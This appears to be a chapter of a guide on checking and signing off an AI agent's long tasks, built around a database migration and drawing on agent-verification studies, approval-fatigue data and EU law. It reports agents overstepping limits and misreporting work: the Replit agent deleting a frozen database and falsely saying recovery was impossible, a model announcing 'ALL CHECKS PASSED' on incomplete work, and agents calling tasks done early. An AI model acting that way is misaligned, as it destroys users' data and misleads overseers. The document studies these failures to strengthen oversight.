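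The checker also needs its own access to the evidence. If it sees only the request and the agent's final answer, it has to guess. A checker of this kind in *trajectory-judge* (2026) had a false-alarm rate of 33%, even though its instructions stated that being unable to verify something isn't evidence of failure. Reading the trace is better, but the trace covers only what the agent looked at. In the migration, the data team can give the checker a read-only account on both databases. It can then count the customers in the new table itself, and the agent's description of the import no longer matters. (If the team has a script that compares the tables, the script should decide. The checker is more useful for reading the customer letter, or for searching the trace for signs that the agent sent addresses to an outside service.)

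Finally, the checker must make different mistakes from the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the probability of accepting wrong work as

P(wrong) × P(accept | wrong)

where the second factor refers to the errors this particular agent makes. A checker can be excellent at spotting errors in general and still miss the ones that matter here. If the agent thinks "records processed" means "records stored", a second session of the same model may well think so too. Both StructAgent and LongHorizon-Harness use one model for every role by default, which keeps their comparisons simple but leaves them exposed to this problem.

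Adding more checkers doesn't solve it. Suppose every checker accepts a share s of the agent's errors because they all have the same blind spot, and each independently accepts any other error with probability r. Then k checkers all accept a wrong piece of work with probability

s + (1 − s)r^k

If 50 of 1,000 subtasks are wrong, a checker that accepts 20% of wrong work will miss about 10 errors. Three such checkers would together miss fewer than one on average if their mistakes were unrelated. But suppose all the checkers accept the same 15% of wrong work, and each independently accepts about 6% of the rest. Each checker still accepts 20% of wrong work, but the three together miss seven or eight errors, and adding more checkers would never bring the average below 7.5. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) derives a more general version of this limit, which covers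 both repeated runs of one checker and a family of related models.

Models from different companies may share fewer blind spots. In the study of rubrics, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16% in research tasks and 21% in coding. Whether this is low depends on how often the models err. If overlap means the share of all errors made by either of two models that both make, two checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time, with independent errors, would overlap by about 5%. The study compared checkers with one another, but the manager needs to know how much a checker's errors overlap with the agent's.

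Better agents may make the checker's job harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect. Strong models made fewer visible errors, and the rest of a solution was usually consistent with an early mistake, so checkers accepted their wrong solutions more often. The study tested written solutions, not agents' work, but an agent's report of an incomplete import can also be consistent and show no obvious errors.

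Finding out whether a checker shares an agent's blind spots requires testing it on that agent's errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) does this with questions about medical images. Six models judge every wrong answer that any of them has given, without knowing which model gave it. The paper then compares how lenient each model is towards its own errors and towards the others', which separates a shared blind spot from general leniency. The manager can use a simpler test. Whenever the data team's scripts catch a false completion claim, the team can save the evidence, give it to the AI checker without the scripts' result, and record whether the checker accepts the work. Planted errors are a poor substitute because they may be easier to spot than the agent's own. She won't collect many examples from one migration, but if the checker accepts the import that lost 18,400 customers even once, that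 is enough reason not to rely on it for the other imports.

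## Do verified subtasks add up to a completed task?

Suppose all 40 subtasks of the migration have passed the data team's checks. The migration can still be incomplete, because no check covered it as a whole. The table shows four ways this could happen.

| What went wrong | In the migration | Why the checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| The plan omitted a requirement | People who registered after Saturday's copy of the customer table exist only in the old database | The script compared the new table with Saturday's copy |
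| Two parts don't fit together | The new database stores prices in cents, but the invoicing software reads them as dollars, so a $20 order produces a $2,000 invoice | The team compared the prices with the old ones, and tested the invoicing software on its own sample data |
| Later work broke earlier work | When the agent switched the shop's software over, the installer cut every postal address to 40 characters | The addresses had passed two days earlier, and nobody looked at them again |
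| A shared assumption was wrong | The survey of the old database recorded that account status "C" means closed. It means that the customer buys on credit | The agent converted "C" to "closed", and the team's script expected "closed" |

More thorough checks of the same subtasks would catch few of these problems. No subtask covers the Sunday customers. Checking the prices requires a test that sends a real product from the new database through the invoicing software.

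To find the shortened addresses, the team has to repeat an earlier check before the agent deletes the old database. The script for subtask 17 needs a change first, because the addresses of customers who have moved since the switch will no longer match Saturday's copy. It should list every difference and set aside the changes customers made themselves through the shop, which would leave thousands of shortened addresses.

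The credit customers are the hardest case because the agent and the data team agree. Someone outside the migration, such as an accountant or a credit customer who can't log in, has to notice the problem.

The whole task therefore needs its own acceptance criteria. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the original request at the top of a growing tree of subtasks and ends the job only when the combined result passes a check against that request. In the migration, the data team could follow a few real customers from login to invoice, including one who registered on Sunday and one who buys on credit.

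### Contracts between subtasks

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s in programs that run at the same time. Their solution is the *assume-guarantee contract*, which specifies an assumption (what a part needs from the other parts and its surroundings) and a guarantee (what the part delivers if the assumption holds).

Let A_i be the assumption of subtask i, G_i its guarantee, E the facts about the world that the plan takes for granted, and T the completed task. The subtasks add up to T if five conditions hold:

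1. Each subtask delivers G_i whenever A_i holds.
2. E and the guarantees of the earlier subtasks together imply A_i.
3. No later subtask makes an earlier guarantee false.
4. E and all the guarantees together imply T.
5. E is true.

The data team's checks of individual subtasks cover only the first condition. In the table, the missing Sunday customers violate the fourth condition, the prices violate the second, the shortened addresses violate the third, and the misread status violates the fifth.

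The approved plan contains half of each contract, since a subtask's output and acceptance criteria amount to a guarantee. The plan also lists the manager's assumptions about the world, and she could add what each subtask assumes about the others. The subtask that loads the products would then have the guarantee "prices are whole numbers of cents", and the one that switches the invoicing software would have the assumption "prices are in dollars". Anyone who compared the two would see the mismatch before the agent started work. This only works if both entries are specific, because an assumption like "the invoicing software can read the prices" would have hidden the problem.

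The third condition takes the most work. With 40 subtasks, there are 780 pairs in which a later subtask might damage an earlier one. Narrow permissions eliminate most of them, because a subtask that can't write to the customer table can't shorten the addresses in it. But the permissions also have to apply to the programs the agent starts. In the example, an installer changed the addresses, and it might have used its own account.

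### The limits of proving a plan correct

If the manager's contracts were written in a formal language, a program could check the second, third and fourth conditions before the work began. Researchers have tried to verify agents' plans in roughly this way, mostly for safety rules such as "log in before reading data". In their review, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirements, and compatible with getting the work done.

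Translation errors undermine any formal proof, and a proof that an agent obeyed a rule also doesn't show that it finished the job. For example, an agent that does nothing obeys a rule against deleting the old database too early, but it doesn't complete the task. Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend counting only tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking a rule.

By that measure, blocking unsafe actions can achieve little. In one study in the review, a monitor blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that carried out transactions for customers. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. No other study in the review repeats this result, and the review gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest grade of certainty. But the mechanism is easy to believe, since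 a monitor that judges one action at a time doesn't evaluate where the whole sequence is heading.

A proof also can't establish E, such as what the company meant by "C".

### Correct parts in incomplete work

Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *INTERLOCK*, use a related idea to train agents. They generate practice tasks, such as closing a payroll, from a map of what has to be true when the task is complete. The map contains three kinds of link:

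- *Grounding* connects a decision to the records and rules that justify it.
- *Coupling* connects decisions or results that have to satisfy a condition together, such as several loads on one electrical panel.
- *Realization* connects a decision to everything that has to change because of it.

In the migration, the manager decided to accept customers without an email address. Realization links would connect that decision to the customer table, the invoicing software and any other program that expects an email address.

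The paper's case studies show how a model can get parts of a task right and still fail. In one, Qwen3.6-27B planned electric-vehicle chargers for a campus. It correctly calculated that one panel could take another 53 kW, then assigned it 88.5 kW because it had added in the spare capacity of a second panel. It also left out nine sources of demand. The run ended with the message "ALL CHECKS PASSED", although the plan met only 35 of 44 criteria. Another case shows that agreement between two documents is weak evidence when one agent wrote both. The same model's training timetable matched the version for publication, but both omitted two of the six employees due for training.

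The payroll case is more worrying for anyone who relies on a checklist. An AI judge passed one attempt on all 29 criteria, but a separate audit found that the model had used a 19.5% tax rate where the rule required 22%. A second attempt by the same model contained the same error, so comparing the two would not have exposed it.

Two Qwen models each attempted 3,278 generated tasks five times. An AI judge that could open files and run scripts accepted only attempts that met every mandatory criterion. Each model then trained on 8,957 of its own accepted attempts.

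| Test | Measure | Qwen3.6-27B, before and after | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | Tasks passed | 14.3%, 18.3% | 9.0%, 13.5% |
| JobBench Main (professional work) | Weighted score out of 100 | 14.1, 18.5 | 11.8, 15.0 |
| Harvey LAB (legal work) | Criteria passed | 74.0%, 77.9% | 54.2%, 58.3% |

The gains are consistent but small, and both models still fail more than 80% of the AutomationBench tasks. The legal scores are much higher mainly because they measure the share of criteria met, and a model can meet 78% of the criteria while completing few tasks.

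Hao and colleagues also varied the judge that selected the training examples. With a judge that could only read a text description of the work, the trained 27B model passed 13.2% of the AutomationBench tasks, slightly fewer than before training. It passed 18.3% when the judge could inspect the files and recalculate the results. Both judges used the same underlying model and criteria, so the difference seems to come from access to the work itself.

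### How errors compound

A task can fail because of gaps between subtasks or errors within them, and the errors add up quickly. If each of a task's n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability p^n. At 95% per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. If checks catch and repair 90% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the task succeeds about 95% of the time.

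| | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60% | 13% |
| Checks repair 90% of errors | 95% | 82% |
| Checks repair 99% of errors | 99.5% | 98% |

For a 95% chance on all 40 subtasks of the migration, the checks would have to repair about 97% of the errors.

The steps of a real job are rarely independent. An agent that misreads one date format will probably misread it in every table. If each of ten steps fails 5% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors fall in the same job, to 95%, if the errors always occur together. For the same average error rate, a flawless job is more likely when errors cluster in the same jobs than when steps fail independently. For example, if the agent succeeds at 99% of steps in half its jobs and 91% in the other half, it completes ten steps without an error 65% of the time.

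Good checks greatly reduce this uncertainty. If each step has a 0.5% error rate, the chance that all ten steps are correct is between 95% and 99.5%, however the errors cluster.

Dependence is more harmful if the agent gets worse as the job goes on. If its success rate starts at 95% and falls by one percentage point per step, it completes ten steps in a row only 37% of the time. A manager who measured the rate on the first few subtasks would greatly overestimate the agent's chance of finishing the job.

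None of these figures accounts for gaps between subtasks. If one plan in ten has such a gap, the 95% falls to 86%, and better checks of individual subtasks cannot raise it above 90%.

### Whether mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the compounding formula around to ask how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s. The answer is

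H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When s is one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right can complete a task of 138. An improvement that barely shows on a short test therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake.

They then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

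To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. This happened in larger models too, but errors in the history had little effect on models that reason at length before they answer. With this kind of reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

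Since current agents generally reason before they act, this effect may be small for the migration agent. The experiment was also very different from ordinary work, because the models had no tools for inspecting the current state and recovering from mistakes. Still, the manager can easily guard against the effect after a failed check by having the agent continue in a fresh session that contains the corrected state but not the history of the mistake.

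However, Shen and colleagues found that in multi-agent systems, newly started agents made up to 2.3 times as many tool errors in their first two steps as later on, and they suspect that the agents lacked background. A fresh session therefore needs the plan and a progress file, as in Anthropic's design.

### Voting on a million steps

In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed that a language model can complete an extremely long task without error. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1).

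A separate call to the model chose each move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was ahead of every other by a fixed number of votes, k. If the model is right with probability p, always makes the same alternative mistake otherwise, and gives independent answers, the wrong move wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. A few extra votes per move can therefore keep errors from accumulating over a long task, as long as the errors are independent.

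Most ordinary work lacks the features that made this possible. In the puzzle, the number and size of the steps are known in advance, and a fixed strategy determines the one correct answer to each. Votes are easy to count because correct answers are identical, whereas two correct import scripts can look completely different. The system can also collect any number of votes without changing anything, but some steps in ordinary work, such as deleting a database, can't be repeated to compare the results.

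Some of the migration work suits voting. If the company wanted to sort customers into businesses and private individuals by name, an agent could classify each name several times. But voting would not help with status "C", because every vote would rely on the same mistaken survey and the wrong answer would win by a wide margin.

### Chained tasks

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on several ordinary computer tasks in one session. It joined desktop tasks from OSWorld into 347 chains of two to four tasks. Agents received either the whole chain at once or one task at a time, with 75 actions per task in both cases. A chain counted as complete only if every task in it passed its original test.

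| Model | Whole chain at once: chains complete | Whole chain at once: tasks complete | One at a time: chains complete | One at a time: tasks complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 49% | 31% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 32% | 17% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 23% | 10% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 18% | 2% | 23% |

Compounding accounts for the gap between the 63% of tasks and the 31% of chains that GPT-5.5 completed. If it completed each task independently with a probability of 63%, it would complete about 27% of chains of these lengths. The actual figure is slightly higher, so these results don't show that chaining tasks lowers the completion rate by more than compounding would.

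That may be because of how the researchers built the chains. They rejected combinations in which one task would destroy something another needed, which was necessary for a fair test but removed many of the conflicts found in a real job. When agents received one task at a time, a program scored each task as soon as it was finished, so later work could change the result without changing the score. Some of the 31% may therefore have ended with an earlier task broken. The study ran each model only once per chain and presentation, so small differences mean little.

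An AI judge sorted 320 failures by cause. In 60% of them, the agent had produced roughly the right file but with a wrong value or format. When tasks arrived one at a time, in another 15% the agent took at most one action on a later task before declaring it done. A manager who checks only the first few subtasks carefully could miss failures of this kind.

### Repeated attempts

If one attempt fails, the manager could have the agent try again. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. It covered 12 models in up to five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each combination, for 53,100 runs in total.

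| | One attempt passes | At least one of three passes | All three pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all combinations | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, if attempts were independent and tasks equally hard | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

The last row is calculated from the 62.5% single-attempt pass rate, assuming that attempts are independent. Astra's real attempts were much more alike. It failed all three about a quarter of the time, compared with 5% for independent attempts. Another try is therefore much less useful than it would be if attempts were independent. The middle column also assumes that somebody can tell which of the three attempts passed. Without a check, having three answers may not help the manager at all.

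Some of the variation between attempts came from the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it grade the same 40 submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. The judge agreed with people on individual criteria in 250 of 278 cases, but nobody compared their verdicts on whole tasks.

The grading was also strict. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name the files that supported the choice. Most of those 331 would have satisfied a user who only wanted a place to eat. But 9.9% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion broke a safety criterion, such as by disclosing a private calendar entry.

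### How often to check

Retries and repairs take time, and the longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work the agent builds on it. But checking constantly wastes time too. The best number of hours of work between checks, T, depends on the number of errors per hour of work, r, and the hours that one check takes, c. Assume that the agent has to redo everything it did between an error and the next check.

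Each check costs c hours, so checking costs c/T per hour of work. An error occurs in an interval with probability of about rT, on average halfway through, so it wastes T/2 hours. That comes to rT/2 per hour of work. The total overhead is

c/T + rT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where they are equal, at

T = √(2c/r)

Engineers have used this formula since the 1970s to decide how often a long computation should save its state. If a check takes 15 minutes and the agent makes one error every 20 hours, then c = 0.25, r = 0.05 and T is about 3.2 hours. The overhead is 16% of working time, half of it for checks and half for redoing work.

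The manager doesn't need to know r precisely. If she checks twice as often as she should, or half as often, the overhead rises only from 16% to 20%. An estimate of r that is wrong by a factor of four has the same effect.

An imperfect check misses some errors, which then continue to waste work until a later check finds them. If each check catches an existing error with probability d, an error survives an average of (1 − d)/d extra intervals. The best interval becomes

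T = √(2cd / (r(2 − d)))

| Time per check | Catches every error | Catches 90% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (a script) | 49 minutes | 44 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 3.2 hours | 2.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 2 hours (a detailed review) | 8.9 hours | 8.1 hours | 5.2 hours |

This assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching an error the last one missed, which isn't true when the checks share a blind spot.

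The formula also counts only wasted hours, so it doesn't apply to errors that harm customers before a check finds them, or before an irreversible step, where the manager should always require a check. And it may put a check in the middle of an import, when a half-filled table would fail even if the import is going well. It makes more sense to check at the end of each subtask and use the formula to find subtasks that run too long without a check.

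### Agents check late

Agents don't spread their checks out in this way on their own. Shen and colleagues examined 193 runs on 45 command-line tasks, with three models and three scaffolds. GPT-5.5 classified what the agents wrote at each step as planning, acting, verifying and so on. Verification took up at most 14% of the output. It was almost absent early in a run and peaked at the end.

The amount of checking isn't obviously too small. Checks take about 8% of working time in the example with a 3.2-hour interval, although shares of text and time aren't directly comparable. The timing is harder to justify. An agent that makes one error every 20 hours wastes an average of 7.4 hours if it works for 20 hours and checks only at the end. If it checked every 3.2 hours, it would waste about 1.5 hours and spend 1.6 hours on checks.

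The researchers also divided the runs into three equal groups by the share of output that went to verification. The pass rate was 36% in the lowest group and 74% in the highest, so about a quarter of the runs failed even in the group that verified most. No run passed without any verification. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show that more checking would double the success rate. An agent that is stuck may run out of time before it has a working solution to verify, and easier tasks could leave more room for checking.

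An experiment could settle this by requiring some agents, chosen at random, to check their work at fixed intervals and letting the rest work as usual. The manager doesn't have to wait for the result, because the data team checks each subtask whether or not the agent has.

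## Who signs off, and what must that person see?

The data team can report that 39 subtasks have passed their checks, but it can't decide for the company that the old database may go. That decision needs someone who will answer for it. In the migration this is the manager, and her sign-off means little unless she meets five conditions:

- the record gives her own name, not just her department's;
- she knows the customer records and the company's software well enough to recognise a bad result;
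- she has time to look;
- she can open the evidence without asking the agent for it;
- she can refuse, and her refusal stops the work.

The last condition is easy to neglect. If her director has already told customers that the new system starts on Friday, it will start then even if she refuses to sign off. Gaps in her knowledge are easier to fix. If she can't judge a backup, the head of the data team can sign for it, as long as one person still accepts the whole job.

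### Approving commands and accepting an outcome

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on changes (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). According to SFist (2025), it also ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them. A student essay, *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and adds that the agent invented 4,000 users.

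When Lemkin asked whether he could recover the data, the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide describes a rollback that also reverses database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent, though the guide would have answered his question.

Huang uses the incident to distinguish approving operations from authorising an outcome. When a tool has its user approve one command at a time, the record may list 47 approvals but not their combined result. In the migration, a manager could reasonably approve both "export the customer table" and "import the file and skip bad records" without having decided to accept the resulting loss of 18,400 customers.

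The Replit case is an awkward example of this, though, because Lemkin hadn't approved the deletion. A freeze that Replit enforced through access rights would have blocked it. Judging the outcome would have come too late, since the records were already gone. The manager should therefore individually approve the few operations that nobody can undo, and accept everything else based on its outcome.

### What happens when people approve too much

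Asking her to approve every command would not make the migration safer for long. People get used to approving, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. They also tend to rely too much on automated systems, a tendency called *automation bias*. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students a reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those students missed events that the aid failed to flag, and some followed its wrong advice even though their instruments contradicted it.

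The largest recent dataset, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), shows that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command. That rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. But 62% of users have at some point turned off permission requests, either altogether or for shell commands.

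To find out whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

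Auto mode, in which a separate model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same 1,053. People caught only six commands that it had let through, so having both review every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing to lose, and someone guarding her company's database might pay more attention. The drop after 50 requests could partly reflect differences between testers who reached that point and those who didn't. Even so, a catch rate several times higher would be poor protection for a database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

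The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to challenge a plan. This suggests that the manager will give more thought to one substantial decision than to her fiftieth small one. It doesn't show that users find the mistakes in a plan, which participants in the earlier experiments on plans often missed.

### Reviewers at a company that doubled its output

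Even people who want to review carefully have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

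The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares mean that about nine times as many changes were merged or closed without any human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without a comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fixed capacity for thorough review, and the extra changes were approved quickly or left to software.

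Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the missing comments are only a rough sign of less attention. Quality didn't visibly collapse either. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that nobody has found yet, and the number of reversals can rise without raising their share when the total number of changes is also rising. The company also paid for unlimited AI tools and had unusually favourable conditions, so other firms may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

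*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar strain elsewhere. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell by about half from early 2024, whether or not the changes showed signs of AI use. Human review was rarest for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% overall, and to around 40% in repositories that were active throughout. For other changes with signs of AI use, most of the shortfall in human review disappeared once the paper gave each contributor proper weight, so a few prolific people may account for it.

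However, in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones, although people merged them faster. At the company with the doubling target, a developer's AI-written changes also drew about 9% more comments than her other changes of the same size. Reviewers therefore don't appear to approve work without careful review because it comes from an AI. They have too much work of every kind, as will a manager with 40 subtasks and other duties.

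### What belongs in the evidence file

The manager should spend her time on what might change her decision. She needs an *evidence file*, a short document that the data team compiles from its own records and the approved plan. Here is one she would read just before the agent deletes the old database.

| Entry | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| The plan and its changes | Version 3. Since the first approval she has allowed customers without an email address and given new numbers to customers who shared one |
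| Results | 112 acceptance criteria in subtasks 1 to 39. Of these, 107 passed at the first attempt, 3 passed after repairs, 1 failed and the team skipped 1 |
| Failed | Subtask 24: 60 invoices refer to orders that don't exist |
| Skipped | Subtask 34: nobody tested the shop under Christmas traffic, because the spare server was too small |
| Never checked | Whether the postal addresses were right in the first place; whether programs missing from the company's own list use the old database |
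| Conditions for deletion | The restored backup matches. The access log shows that a tax report read the old database last night |

Each result should link to the raw output and show who ran the check, when they ran it, and the version of the plan. The time matters because later work can break something that passed earlier. The three repaired criteria need their own line because an agent that gets several attempts can sometimes pass a weak check by luck, or by fixing only what the check tests.

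The agent's own summary can go at the back, where it may help her to find things without colouring how she reads the rest.

The entry on what nobody checked is the hardest to write because no script produces it. The data team can start from the goal and assumptions in the plan and mark any that have no criterion. Each team member can also name something they would have examined with another day. The list will never be complete, but a blank entry probably means that nobody tried to write one, so it should worry the manager more than a long list.

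### Inspecting ten subtasks out of 40

The manager can't reopen the evidence for every subtask. Suppose checking one subtask's raw results takes her six minutes and she has an hour, so she picks ten of the 40 at random. Suppose also that four of the 40 are bad, meaning the file shows a pass although the work is wrong.

To find the chance that she misses all four, consider the bad subtasks one at a time. There are 30 subtasks outside her sample, so the chance that the first bad one is among them is 30/40. If it is, 29 of the remaining 39 subtasks are outside her sample, and the chance for the next bad one is 29/39. Continuing in this way gives

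(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) = 0.30

For N subtasks, of which k are bad and she inspects n, the general formula is

C(N − n, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Subtasks inspected | She misses all four | She finds all four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | less than 0.01% |
| 10 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 30% |

A sample is therefore much better for discovering that something is wrong than for finding everything that is wrong. If one of her ten subtasks is bad, she shouldn't just have it repaired and sign, because one in ten suggests about four in 40, which would leave three among the subtasks she hasn't opened. A clean sample is only mildly reassuring. Even if nine of the 40 were bad, ten random ones would all be good about 5% of the time.

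These figures assume that she recognises every bad subtask she opens. If she recognises only half of those she opens, she will miss all four 58% of the time. The experiment with the planted commands suggests that someone in a hurry may recognise fewer than half.

Random choice also ignores that some subtasks matter more than others. It is better to check subtasks in order of expected loss, which is the chance that a subtask is faulty multiplied by the damage the fault would cause. Suppose the list of customers whose records break the new rules has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would cost $2,000 to fix. The expected loss is $200. If the backup has only a 2% chance of being faulty, but deleting the old database without a good backup would cost the company $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000. She should open the backup test first, even though the backup is probably fine.

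Her estimates of these chances will be rough, but some signs of risk are easy to see, such as a step that nobody can undo, a check that covers only part of the work, a criterion that failed before it passed, or a subtask that changed after the plan was approved. If her judgement gives each of the four bad subtasks an independent 60% chance of being in her ten, she will miss all four only 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴).

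She should choose two or three of the ten places at random, because she may be wrong about where the risk lies. Random choices, like the data team's sample of customers, are also hard for the agent to predict.

### A sign-off, from start to finish

On the fifth day, the manager reviews the evidence file. She starts with the plan, to confirm that she made both of the changes it lists and that the data team ran its checks against version 3.

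Next she looks at the exceptions. The 60 invoices without orders have no orders in the old database either, because somebody deleted them years ago, so the agent copied the invoices correctly. The criterion was stricter than the company needs. She may waive it, but she has to record the waiver in the plan as a change under her name. Otherwise a later reader would find a failed criterion and an acceptance, with no explanation of why the work was accepted.

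The skipped traffic test is different because the shop might fail in December. But the new database works today, and the company can run the test later on a rented server.

Then she opens the raw results for her ten subtasks, starting with the backup and the customer load. She finds nothing wrong.

That leaves the tax report, which used the old database last night. The plan requires 24 hours without any application using that database, so the criterion has failed. The data team offers to switch the report to the new database and wait another day. But the manager knows that the report runs only once a month, which the agent had no reason to know and the check could not reveal. It appeared in the log only because the month ended during the migration, and a 24-hour check would usually miss another monthly program.

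She records three decisions.

| Part of the work | Decision | What she writes |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying, building, loading and backing up | Acceptance | Complete under version 3, with the criterion for invoices waived |
| Switching the applications | Conditional acceptance | The data team tests the shop under Christmas traffic within two weeks and reports to her. The old database stays until the shop passes |
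| Deleting the old database | Refusal | The 24-hour criterion failed and is too short. The team must first find every program that used the old database in the past year |

A conditional acceptance must state a condition that someone can check, who has to meet it, by when, and what happens if they don't. "Accepted, subject to further testing" includes at most the first of these. The company must also be able to undo what was accepted. The person signing off can conditionally accept the applications because the old database still exists, but can't sensibly do the same for the database's deletion, which couldn't be undone if a later test failed.

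Because of the refusal, the company has to pay for two databases for now. The agent's access expires after six days, so someone will have to renew it or delete the database by hand. Losing the tax records would be much worse. When the team has found and switched every program, it will issue a new version of the plan, and she will decide about the deletion separately. She can accept the migration as a whole only after the team has inspected the old server.

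### What existing rules require

Few rules deal with the acceptance of an agent's finished work. The best known, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, comes close only in how it treats the person in charge. It requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

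For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the article also requires at least two people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" to each confirm an identification before the organisation acts on it. It allows exceptions for police and border work where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Competence, training and authority would also be good criteria for choosing anyone who signs off on an agent's work.

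None of this is in force yet for most systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An agent that copies customer records would probably not count as high-risk, unlike one that screens job applicants.

Huang objects that Article 14 does not specify the level at which oversight must operate. A company could show that a person was able to stop every command, and nobody would have to judge the commands' combined effect. This is a fair reading of the text. Still, a law that covers both medical devices and exam grading could hardly prescribe an evidence file for each, and Article 14 does require oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy, a requirement that could be met with such a file.

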